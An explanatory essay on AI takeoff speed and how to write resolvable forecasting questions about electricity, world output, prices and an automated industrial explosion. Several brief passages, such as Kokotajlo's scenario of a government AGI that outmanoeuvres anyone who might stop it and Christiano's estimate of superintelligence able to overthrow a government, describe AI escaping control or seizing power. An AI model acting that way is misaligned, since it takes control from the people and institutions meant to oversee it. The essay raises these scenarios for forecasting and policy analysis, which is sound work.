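# Physical indicators of AI takeoff speed, and how to write forecasting questions on them

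## Takeoff speed and what makes a forecast checkable

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI that transforms it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The debate is mainly about what happens around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do. Some researchers expect technology to become unrecognisable within a year or so of that point. Others expect the change to take several years and to show in the economy before AGI arrives. A third group expects no abrupt change and thinks AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Most of the argument has used terms too vague to show that anyone is wrong. Forecasting questions about physical quantities (electricity, chips, steel, robots) are one way to make the claims more precise.

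### Abilities and effects

The best-known classes come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at a machine radically smarter than that. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, a slow one decades or centuries. Behind the classes is a simple model, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as an equation:

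rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement speeds up the next. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise during the takeoff and recalcitrance to probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

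The guide argues that this is unconvincing, using Google as an example. Suppose Google makes web search 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback loop stays weak unless a project produces most of its own inputs. Much of the debate in late 2026 was about how close AI companies had come to doing that.

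(Usage has drifted since 2014. A takeoff of a few years, which Bostrom would have filed under moderate, is what most people now call slow.)

Bostrom times takeoff by what machines can do. Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, separates this from AI's effect on the world. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff speed is the time between AI having a significant effect on the world and having a transformative one. For the economy, Davidson puts the start at roughly $5 trillion a year of added world output and the end at something like a tenfold rise in the growth rate. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but regulation and safety worries could keep very able AI out of the economy for decades. Impact takeoff could also be faster than capabilities takeoff if firms adopt each new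 generation of AI more quickly than the last. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited intellectual labour raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and the level of technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add a stage, deployment, between ability and transformation. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. It is unclear how far this example applies to AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, much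 faster than electric motors spread.

### Three views

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) uses progress in physical technology to compare the positions most people in the takeoff-speed debate now hold.

On the first view, software-led fast takeoff, AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months, before factories and power plants change much. Better AI gets more research progress out of the same chips and roughly the same data, which produces still better AI, and this loop continues a long way before it stops. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds this view. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion, he put the chance of such a loop within about three years above 50%.

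The other participant was Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who gave it 10–20% and whose median date for full automation is 2040. That places Erdil closest to slow takeoff, a transformation spread over years with large economic effects before the fastest phase. This view still includes a feedback loop, but the loop has to run through chip plants, robots and power supply as well as code, and the physical parts take time to build. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test for slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative, since Cotra's slow scenario still goes from automated science to a world out of science fiction in a matter of years.

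The third view is that there will be no takeoff, and that AI will spread as earlier technologies did while growth stays near its historical range. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) state this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products from them and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, so transformative effects will take decades. Narayanan has kept this view as models have become more capable, predicting in a September 2026 note that even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no discontinuity, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. The note's precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster and still need engineers. This precedent covers one occupation over about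 a year and involves AI that leaves some of the work to people, so it is only weak evidence about AGI in the full sense.

Forecasts of when takeoff might start moved sharply in November 2026, when METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. In response, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly AI that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers in the world. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence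 powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not (*Quickly, There’s No Time*, 2026).

These people follow AI closely and mostly take fast takeoff seriously, so they are not a representative sample of expert opinion. They are also predicting dates for different things. Mowshowitz lists six answers to the question "time until what?", including an AI system with given abilities, an effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Nearly all the November forecasts are about the first of these. Someone could accept all of those forecasts and still hold any of the three views about what comes next.

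AI policy depends heavily on expected takeoff speed. Cotra argues that a fast takeoff would turn a six-month lead in AI into a lead of centuries in weapons. The first country to AGI could then impose its will on the rest. Davidson adds that a faster takeoff leaves less time for warning signs to appear and for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Lifland and colleagues accordingly want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and would rather build up society's resilience. The two camps recommend nearly opposite policies, in good part because they disagree about takeoff speed, and evidence could in principle narrow that disagreement.

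### What a forecasting question consists of

Take the claim "AI is about to set off an industrial boom." Nobody who says this can be wrong, since "about to" has no end date and "boom" has no size. Here is a version that someone could check:

> Will the world generate at least 1.5 times as much electricity in some calendar year from 2027 to 2032 as in its highest year up to and including 2026, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*?

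The question specifies a quantity (electricity generated in a year), a threshold, a deadline and a source. The threshold is illustrative. If 2026 is the peak year, reaching it takes growth of about 7% a year for six years. The question uses a previous-peak test, which compares generation with the highest earlier year so that a rebound from a slump doesn't count as growth.

The last part of a question is its rules for hard cases, which the forecasting platform Metaculus covers at some length in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Statisticians revise their figures, so the rules might say that the first edition to cover 2032 settles the question and supplies both numbers in the comparison. The publisher might fold, so the rules also name a substitute, such as the International Energy Agency. If neither body has published by the end of 2034, the platform annuls the question, which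 means it scores no one's forecast. Even small gaps in the wording matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* starts with "Will Congress do a good job?", changes this to whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026, and then specifies the first update of one newspaper's tracker after that date. Without the last change, two pollsters could give different answers for the same day.

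A common check on the result is the clairvoyance test, due to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking the author what it meant. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrow questions that each cover only part of the original idea, for instance on the country's rank by economic output, the dollar's place among reserve currencies and the size of the federal debt.

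The electricity question has the same weakness in two respects. First, it does not mention AI, so electric cars and air conditioning could in principle produce a "yes". Davidson addresses a similar problem for economic growth by arguing that if growth accelerates and there is no other compelling explanation, it is reasonable to credit AI with most of it. That argument seems right for very large jumps but rather weak for small ones. Second, the calendar deadline mixes up when AGI arrives with how fast things move afterwards. A "no" in 2032 would be consistent with either a slow takeoff or a fast one that starts in 2033. A question about speed alone has to start its clock at a defined AI milestone, and the question writer then needs a test for that milestone too.

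Scoring gives forecasters a reason to state their true beliefs. Under the log score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The score is 0 if they were certain of the right answer and minus infinity if they called it impossible. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and states a probability q can expect a score of 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. They would score −0.61 on average by stating 70%, compared with −0.76 for 90% and −0.69 for 50%. If nobody can determine the outcome, the forecasts can't be scored, and no one learns whose view of the world was more accurate. This risk is greater for long-range questions because, as *Types of specification problems in forecasting* observes, the world has more time to change in ways that make the question impossible to settle.

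Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of takeoff forecasting. But in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could grade their group's own takeoff scenario because it made many numerical predictions. They found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that to about 75%.

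### Why physical quantities

Those grades rest largely on measures of AI itself. Test scores and company reports come out faster than industrial statistics and are closer to what believers in a fast takeoff care about, but they become less useful over time, whereas a kilowatt-hour will still be the same unit in 2032. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. Test questions also leak into training data. A question written today about a 2032 benchmark score may well refer to a test that nobody runs any more.

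Company statements have a different weakness, which is that outsiders often cannot check them. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is among the best evidence of this kind, since METR saw internal data. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. The estimate may be sound, but it is a poor basis for settling a question between people who distrust each other. Electricity is easier to check because it has many independent observers, such as grid operators, fuel suppliers and customs offices, and a country would struggle to hide a doubling of its output from all of them. Not all physical indicators are public, though. Sarma and colleagues warn that the inputs to AI, including computing power, are often proprietary, and that a given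 amount of computing does not determine what the resulting AI can do.

The main worry about physical indicators is that they move too late. Davidson concedes that signs in the economy may appear only long after dangerous abilities exist. This lag is the biggest problem in a software-led fast takeoff, where AI improves rapidly while physical technology barely changes, and the statistics for those months would look the same as if no takeoff were coming. Tracking abilities directly gives a better warning of dangerous AI. Sarma and colleagues also advise this for safety measures, though they think labour and education policy can wait for economic effects. Physical series are better suited to distinguishing the three views over a period of years. If industrial output were still growing at its old rate five years after AGI, with no deliberate slowdown to explain it, that would be strong evidence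 against both takeoff views.

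## Defining fast and slow by the growth of world output

World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Christiano's 2018 test, the best-known numerical definition of takeoff speed, uses it. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one.

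The four-year doubling must be "complete", meaning that it ends before the one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles normally also lies inside a four-year interval in which output at least doubles.

### The arithmetic of the test

An economy that doubles in T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which is 9.05% for an eight-year doubling, 18.9% for a four-year doubling, 41.4% for a two-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. Growth of 30% a year, another common threshold in forecasting questions, doubles output in 2.6 years. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff requires four years of growth at about six times the present rate.

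The test depends on dates as well as speed. Suppose the first one-year doubling starts in January 2030, and output grows by 3% in 2026. For takeoff to count as slow, growth would have to average 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 and expects it to double output within a year is nearly committed to predicting a fast takeoff, however gradually they expect AI to improve.

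The discussion post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a related objection. The AI-driven part of the economy could grow steadily for years while it is too small to notice, then overtake the rest almost at once. The graph of world output would look abrupt even though technical progress was gradual.

Christiano replied with a small model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and total output is AI output plus human output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 1 and the total is 2. A year later, AI output is 3 and the total is 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so the total rose 1.98-fold over those four years, just short of a doubling. Christiano counts it as more than a doubling because human output would have grown too. With human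 growth of 3% a year, the rise is about 2.2-fold and takeoff is slow.

The result depends on how fast AI output grows. If AI output is now a times the rest of world output and multiplies by r each year while the rest stays constant, total output doubles over the next year when 1 + ra = 2(1 + a), or a = 1/(r − 2).

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts (human output = 1) | Rise in total output over the four years before | Verdict |
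|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 2.85-fold | slow |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.98-fold | borderline |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.50-fold | fast |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.12-fold | fast |

The dividing line between fast and slow takeoff is AI output growing by a factor of 2.97 a year if human output is fixed, or about 3.2 if human output grows by 3% a year. If AI output doubles each year, world output never quite doubles within a year.

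Even a takeoff that is fast by this definition can give people some warning through economic growth. In the row where AI output quadruples, total output grows by 9% in one year and 33% in the next before it doubles.

Christiano gave fast takeoff a 30% chance in 2018 and 40–50% in this later reply, with nearly all of the probability on scenarios close to the dividing line. Takeoff might be slower than in the model because of complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than they would separately. Research also needs computers and large experiments, so doubling the supply of labour does not double the rate of discovery. Takeoff might instead be faster than in the model if AI labour goes mostly into AI research, where progress could speed up once AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on complementarity.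 Another participant in the discussion thought it was low enough to ignore, but would expect a slow takeoff if that were wrong.

### Precedents

A fast takeoff by this definition may have happened before. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two periods in historical GWP estimates when output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or fewer. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, probably without any earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because growth picked up gradually enough to count as slow.

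The evidence for both cases is thin. Estimates for prehistory are thousands of years apart, and the older case rests on an extrapolation. Output had grown by $0.6 billion over 15,000 years, but doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace.

A third episode nearly qualified, because output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. AI Impacts did not count this episode because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery. A modern question has the same problem if a war or pandemic cuts output first, and a previous-peak test solves it.

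### What forecasters made of the test

Metaculus has hosted Christiano's test since March 2018 as *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018; question 736). In April 2025, the community forecast was 57% for the slow answer. Metaculus' companion question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022; question 10574), uses eight-year and two-year doublings. WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020; question 5406) asks only whether a four-year doubling will happen before 2050, with no condition on which doubling comes first. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed* (2020) asks whether a year of 30% growth will occur within 15 years of that milestone.

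| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | 57% | 221 | April 2025 |
| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | 61% | 45 | September 2025 |
| Four-year doubling before 2050 | 43% | 92 | October 2025 |
| A year of 30% growth within 15 years after human-level AI | 58% | 174 | October 2025 |
| First year in which world GDP exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | 2055 | 114 | October 2025 |
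| Years from AGI until world GDP is 25% above every earlier year | 3.4 | 65 | October 2025 |

These forecasts are more than a year old, so they do not reflect the AI progress of 2026. Some were probably already out of date when they were recorded, since question 736 gained only one forecaster between April and October 2025. The forecasts are also uncertain, with a range of 2035 to 2123 around the 2055 date. They are unstable too, since in December 2024 Metaculus forecasters had given a four-year doubling before 2050 only a 34% chance.

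Two of the forecasts look inconsistent. Forecasters gave a 57% chance that output will double over four years before it first doubles over one, but only a 43% chance that it will double over four years at all by the same date. The first event can't be more likely than the second, because it requires the second. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap. More likely, forecasters on question 736 were judging which doubling would come first if either happened. In that case, the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 is about 0.43 × 0.57, or 25%, and the chance of a fast takeoff is about 18%. The most likely outcome, at 57%, is that neither doubling happens, which a question about which comes first doesn't cover.

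A question writer has to decide what happens in that case. If the question resolves "no" at its deadline, the same answer covers both the fastest takeoff and no takeoff at all. A forecaster who gives a low probability might then hold either of two opposite views. If the platform annuls the question, the forecast becomes a conditional one, and people who correctly expected no takeoff get no credit. Leaving the question open means that nobody gets a score. It is better to offer three answers: the four-year doubling comes first, the one-year doubling comes first, or neither happens by a fixed date. (A four-year doubling with no one-year doubling before it settles the matter as soon as it is complete, whatever happens later.)

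### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Even a well-written question about output might be about the wrong thing. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo says people care about takeoff speed because they want to know how much time they will have to prevent a disaster. That time runs out at what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but possibly through different AI abilities and with different delays. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the two to happen at the same time.

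In several of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the point of no return comes years before AI speeds up the whole economy. To do that, AI has to be cheaper than the many workers it replaces, and firms have to design products and build factories around it. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market. As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

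He also describes two worlds that Christiano's test would label wrongly. In the first, new inventions take years to spread, so people see many warning signs and worry about AI for years before output growth speeds up. Growth then goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period of growth around 30%. The test labels this takeoff "fast", although society had a long time to prepare. In the second, a government builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might stop it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so a four-year doubling comes first and the test labels the takeoff "slow".

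The historical part of this argument has not held up well. A commenter on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, used data from the Maddison Project, a collection of long-run economic statistics, to argue that growth was already exceptional by 1700. The population of the UK grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the lower rate was extraordinary for its time. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supports his case less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would probably speed up there first. Question writers can use that measure even if they reject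 the rest of the argument.

Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that a visible acceleration might require automating perhaps 30% of human tasks, and by then AI may well be able to do one of the dangerous things too. Both sides are guessing the order in which abilities will arrive, without much evidence.

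A third reply is that GWP is at least concrete. Kokotajlo would rather define slow takeoff by the conditions that matter for safety, such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether many different projects are at the frontier. He admits that this definition lacks precise resolution criteria. That imprecision may be worth accepting when planning safety work, but a forecasting question has to be resolvable. Kokotajlo does accept the market value of leading AI companies, which anyone can look up, as a significantly better proxy than GWP.

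### Measured output depends on prices

Statisticians compare output across years using a price index, which removes the effect of changing prices. When some prices collapse, the choice of index can change the result enormously. Suppose an economy spends $50 on software and $50 on housing. AI then makes software cheaper, while the price of housing and total spending stay the same. One way to measure real output is to divide total spending by the cost of the original basket of goods.

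If software becomes 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $5 + $50 = $55, and measured output rises 1.82-fold. If software becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs $50.005, and measured output rises 2.00-fold. The further thousandfold drop in price raises measured output by only 10%, because housing makes up nearly the whole cost of the basket.

Many statistical agencies instead use a chained index, which keeps updating the basket. If people keep spending half their money on software as its price falls, a chained index shows output rising by the square root of the price fall, which is 3.2-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. If they spend a shrinking share on software, the result is closer to the fixed-basket figure. The same 10,000-fold fall in price can therefore appear as one doubling of output or as more than six, and Christiano's test depends entirely on how many doublings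 there are and when they happen.

AI statistics already show the problem. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated how fast US production of AI grew in 2025. Spending on AI computing rose by 142%, to $219 billion, and computing capacity rose by 214%. Adjusted for the quality of the output, AI production rose by 2,271%. The adjustment relies mainly on the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. They estimate that this price falls by 94% a year, after allowing for longer answers. In official statistics, it is unusual for quality-adjusted prices to fall by even 20–30% a year.

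In Christiano's model, spending growth of 2.4-fold a year would lead to a slow takeoff, while growth in quality-adjusted production of 24-fold a year would lead to a fast one. These rates could change a great deal before AI is a large part of the economy, so neither result is a forecast. The 24-fold figure is also a doubtful measure of value because benchmark scores may not translate into economic usefulness, as Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge.

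Little of this growth appears in GDP. Firms buy much of their AI as an input to other products, and GDP counts only the final product. Prices for a given quality of AI also fall almost as fast as the quantity rises. If all the quality gains had passed into final goods, US growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, which Korinek and McKelvey treat as an upper bound. They warn that this pattern could change suddenly, because the price of AI may stop falling once it competes directly with human workers. Growth that GDP had missed could then start to appear in it. A jump in measured output might partly reflect this change in prices, even if AI was improving smoothly.

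*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that the tables behind US GDP distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no category just for AI. The three researchers work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, and they expect new government data collection to take many years. Household consumption in the national accounts also leaves out free services. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) estimates that only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for its standard plan in May 2025.

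### Late and revised figures

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank estimate world output by converting national accounts of very uneven quality to a common unit and adding them up. Converting at purchasing power parities, which correct for differences in price levels between countries, usually gives a higher growth rate than converting at market exchange rates, because it gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. Anyone writing a forecasting question has to specify which conversion it uses.

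The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* normally includes an estimate for the previous year each April, but countries keep revising their figures for years afterwards. When Nigeria updated the base year of its accounts in 2014, its measured economy became 89% larger. One such revision barely changes the world total, and ordinary revisions are too small to hide a doubling of world output within a year or to show one that didn't happen. Revisions matter more for the lower thresholds, where a few tenths of a percentage point could determine whether output doubled in eight years.

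The delay matters more in a fast takeoff. If output were doubling every year, the economy would be more than a fifth larger by mid-April than at the end of the year the new figures cover. Annual totals add a further delay. Suppose output is flat until 1 January 2031 and then grows steadily, doubling every 12 months. Total output for 2031 is only 44% above the total for 2030, because most of the growth comes late in the year. Annual totals would first double from 2031 to 2032, and the figures showing this would come out in 2033.

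The international standard for national accounts is also changing. Its 2025 revision makes AI a separate type of software and counts data as an asset, as Coyle and Poquiz describe. Counting more things as investment raises measured output. *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7*, a presentation by the IMF official Sanchez-Munez (2026), gives 2029–30 as the target for all countries to adopt the revised standard. The effect should be far too small to be mistaken for a takeoff, but the change falls in the middle of the period many current forecasts cover, so a question on GWP should require figures compiled under one standard throughout.

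### What physical quantities can repair

Physical quantities can be measured without a price index, so a collapse in software prices or a new accounting standard doesn't change a count of terawatt-hours or tonnes of steel. Korinek and McKelvey begin with physical data, estimating AI computing from the electricity data centres use and checking the result against chip sales. The two methods roughly agree, and adjusting for quality introduces much larger uncertainty.

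Physical counts can also show a change in how an economy works. Coyle and Poquiz argue that if statisticians had kept modern accounts when steam power arrived, the tables would have shown more steam engines and more cotton but not the factory system. To see that system, someone would have had to count new factories and urban textile workers. They suggest national electricity output as a useful indicator of AI use today.

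Christiano's test is easy to apply to a physical series. One can ask whether electricity generation doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year, using the same growth thresholds and again allowing a "neither" answer. But each series covers only part of the economy. Combining electricity, steel and robots into a single index requires choosing weights, and if the weights are prices, the earlier problem with prices returns. Physical counts can also miss improvements in quality. A robot built in 2032 might do ten times the work of one built in 2026 and still count as one robot. Electricity use alone understates the growth of computing capacity in US data centres, because chips have become more efficient. And if most of the gains from AI came as better medicines and software, people's lives could change enormously with little increase in steel production.

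Kokotajlo's objection also applies to physical data. Power plants and factories take years to build, so most physical series would probably speed up no earlier than GWP. A point of no return that came before GWP sped up would usually come before the physical series did too. Chips and data centres are a partial exception, because companies have to build them before running the AI that depends on them.

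## What each view predicts for the physical economy

Both takeoff views predict an eventual industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. They differ on when it would start relative to AGI and whether signs of it would appear beforehand. People who expect no takeoff think production will keep growing roughly as it does now. To turn these positions into forecasts, a question writer needs to know how fast production could grow in an industrial explosion and which industries would show it first.

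### How fast machines could build more machines

The most detailed estimate is in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. It relies on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. The US government builds the tables from business surveys, and the most recent detailed set covers about 400 industries in 2017.

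These tables contain enough information to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. With a single industry, the calculation is short. Suppose that producing $1 of output a year uses up $0.50 of inputs and requires $0.70 of equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year. After paying for inputs and replacements, the industry has $1 − $0.50 − $0.07 = $0.43 left to invest. Each $0.70 of new equipment adds $1 of annual output, so the growth rate is 0.43/0.70, or 0.61 a year. At that rate, compounding continuously, output doubles in 1.1 years. With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

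(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry and I is the identity matrix. A contains the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the replacements for its worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. The left side is the output that remains after replacing used-up inputs and worn-out capital, and the right side is the new capital needed for every industry to grow at rate g. Only one value of g, the von Neumann rate, allows this with positive output in every industry.

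The equation leaves out human labour because robots and computers replace it, but the economy has to build those too. The series assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, so one that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Robots are therefore a small part of what the economy has to produce. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, and plants run the same hours as they do now, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 years.

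The series then adds further obstacles one at a time. Each row of this table includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time, plants keep present hours | Doubling time, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
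| Buildings and equipment take time to deliver | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The claim that a fully automated economy could double every year depends on reinvesting nearly all its output. With ordinary saving, and if plants run the hours they do now, growth is about 26% a year, still roughly eight times the current rate of world growth.

The solution x shows which industries would make up a fast-growing economy, so it matters to question writers as much as the growth rate does. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of US output today to 17%, primary metals such as steel and aluminium from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Data centres and robot manufacturing together would make up only about 2%. Today's economy makes few machine tools because new factories would have no workers to staff them. Once labour is no longer scarce,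 machines that make machines become the most valuable thing to produce, so the economy has to expand those industries before it can expand everything else quickly.

### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. How long it takes to get there can be estimated with a simpler model, in which investors build a fully automated sector beside the existing economy. The sector reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share s of the existing economy's output Y each year. If its capital K grows at rate g when left to itself, then after t years

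K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose that each dollar of annual output requires k dollars of capital. Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens after

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

If g = 0.6, k = 3 and s = 13%, which is roughly the share of US output that now goes into physical capital, then T = ln(14.8)/0.6, or 4.5 years. The second doubling takes only another 1.8 years and the third 1.4, because by then most of the economy is the automated sector. Even a 130-fold cut in investment, to 0.1% of output, would delay the first doubling by only eight years, to 12.5 years.

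On this path, total output rises by 6% in the first year after full automation, 10% in the second, 17% in the third and 26% in the fourth. At the end of the first year, someone looking only at total output might still think nothing unusual was happening.

The series' full model replaces the two sectors with 71 and finds the fastest route from the present US economy while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and primary metals double within months of full automation, because current production is small compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors, because they already make up a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare capacity elsewhere to redirect towards them, and because power plants need a lot of capital.

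| Path for US utilities output | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present plant hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Around the clock, with half-year construction delays and half of output saved | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | not given |

With realistic delays and saving, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years. It takes almost seven if the economy saves only 30% of its output and construction delays average a year. The robot population grows from nearly zero to about 20 million around year four and hundreds of millions by year eight if plants run around the clock. This growth is broadly compatible with a separate Epoch AI study of how fast robot suppliers could expand.

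If we applied Christiano's test to electricity, all these paths would count as slow takeoffs, because output doubles over a four-year interval well before it doubles within a single year. Output never doubles within a year if power plants keep running their present hours. The paths would count as slow even if AI went from human level to far beyond it in a month.

Prices might be an earlier indicator than quantities. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would initially cost more. Idle factories would reopen, and factory employment might rise during the boom. A forecaster who expects automation to bring cheap goods and factories with few workers could misread the first year or two.

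### What these numbers leave out

The dates count from a day on which machines can do all work, and no such day is likely to occur. Investors would need time to react, and the first automated building sites would be slower than later ones, so the first doubling would take longer. But firms will probably have bought many robots and machine tools before the last jobs are automated, which would shorten the wait. The series doesn't estimate which effect is larger. It also doesn't show that AGI leads to full automation. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because remote work includes spatial reasoning and real-time control. This is plausible, but someone could accept the production figures and still reject the claim that robot dexterity follows from AGI.

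The model also solves for the investment path that an ideal planner would choose. No government or market would direct investment that well, and in the version without consumption growth, the economy saves close to 90% of its output by the fourth year. The figures for four to five years relax the saving assumption but still assume an ideal planner, so they are better read as the fastest plausible path with present techniques than as a central forecast.

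Assuming that technology stays frozen, by contrast, lengthens the estimated doubling time. Later parts of the series let factories choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods from earlier decades, which reduces the doubling time to between four and eight months. New technology might shorten it much further. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) highlights Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that could double in a matter of weeks. Epoch AI also points out that such analysis is very rare. Researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies would be for such an AI to build.

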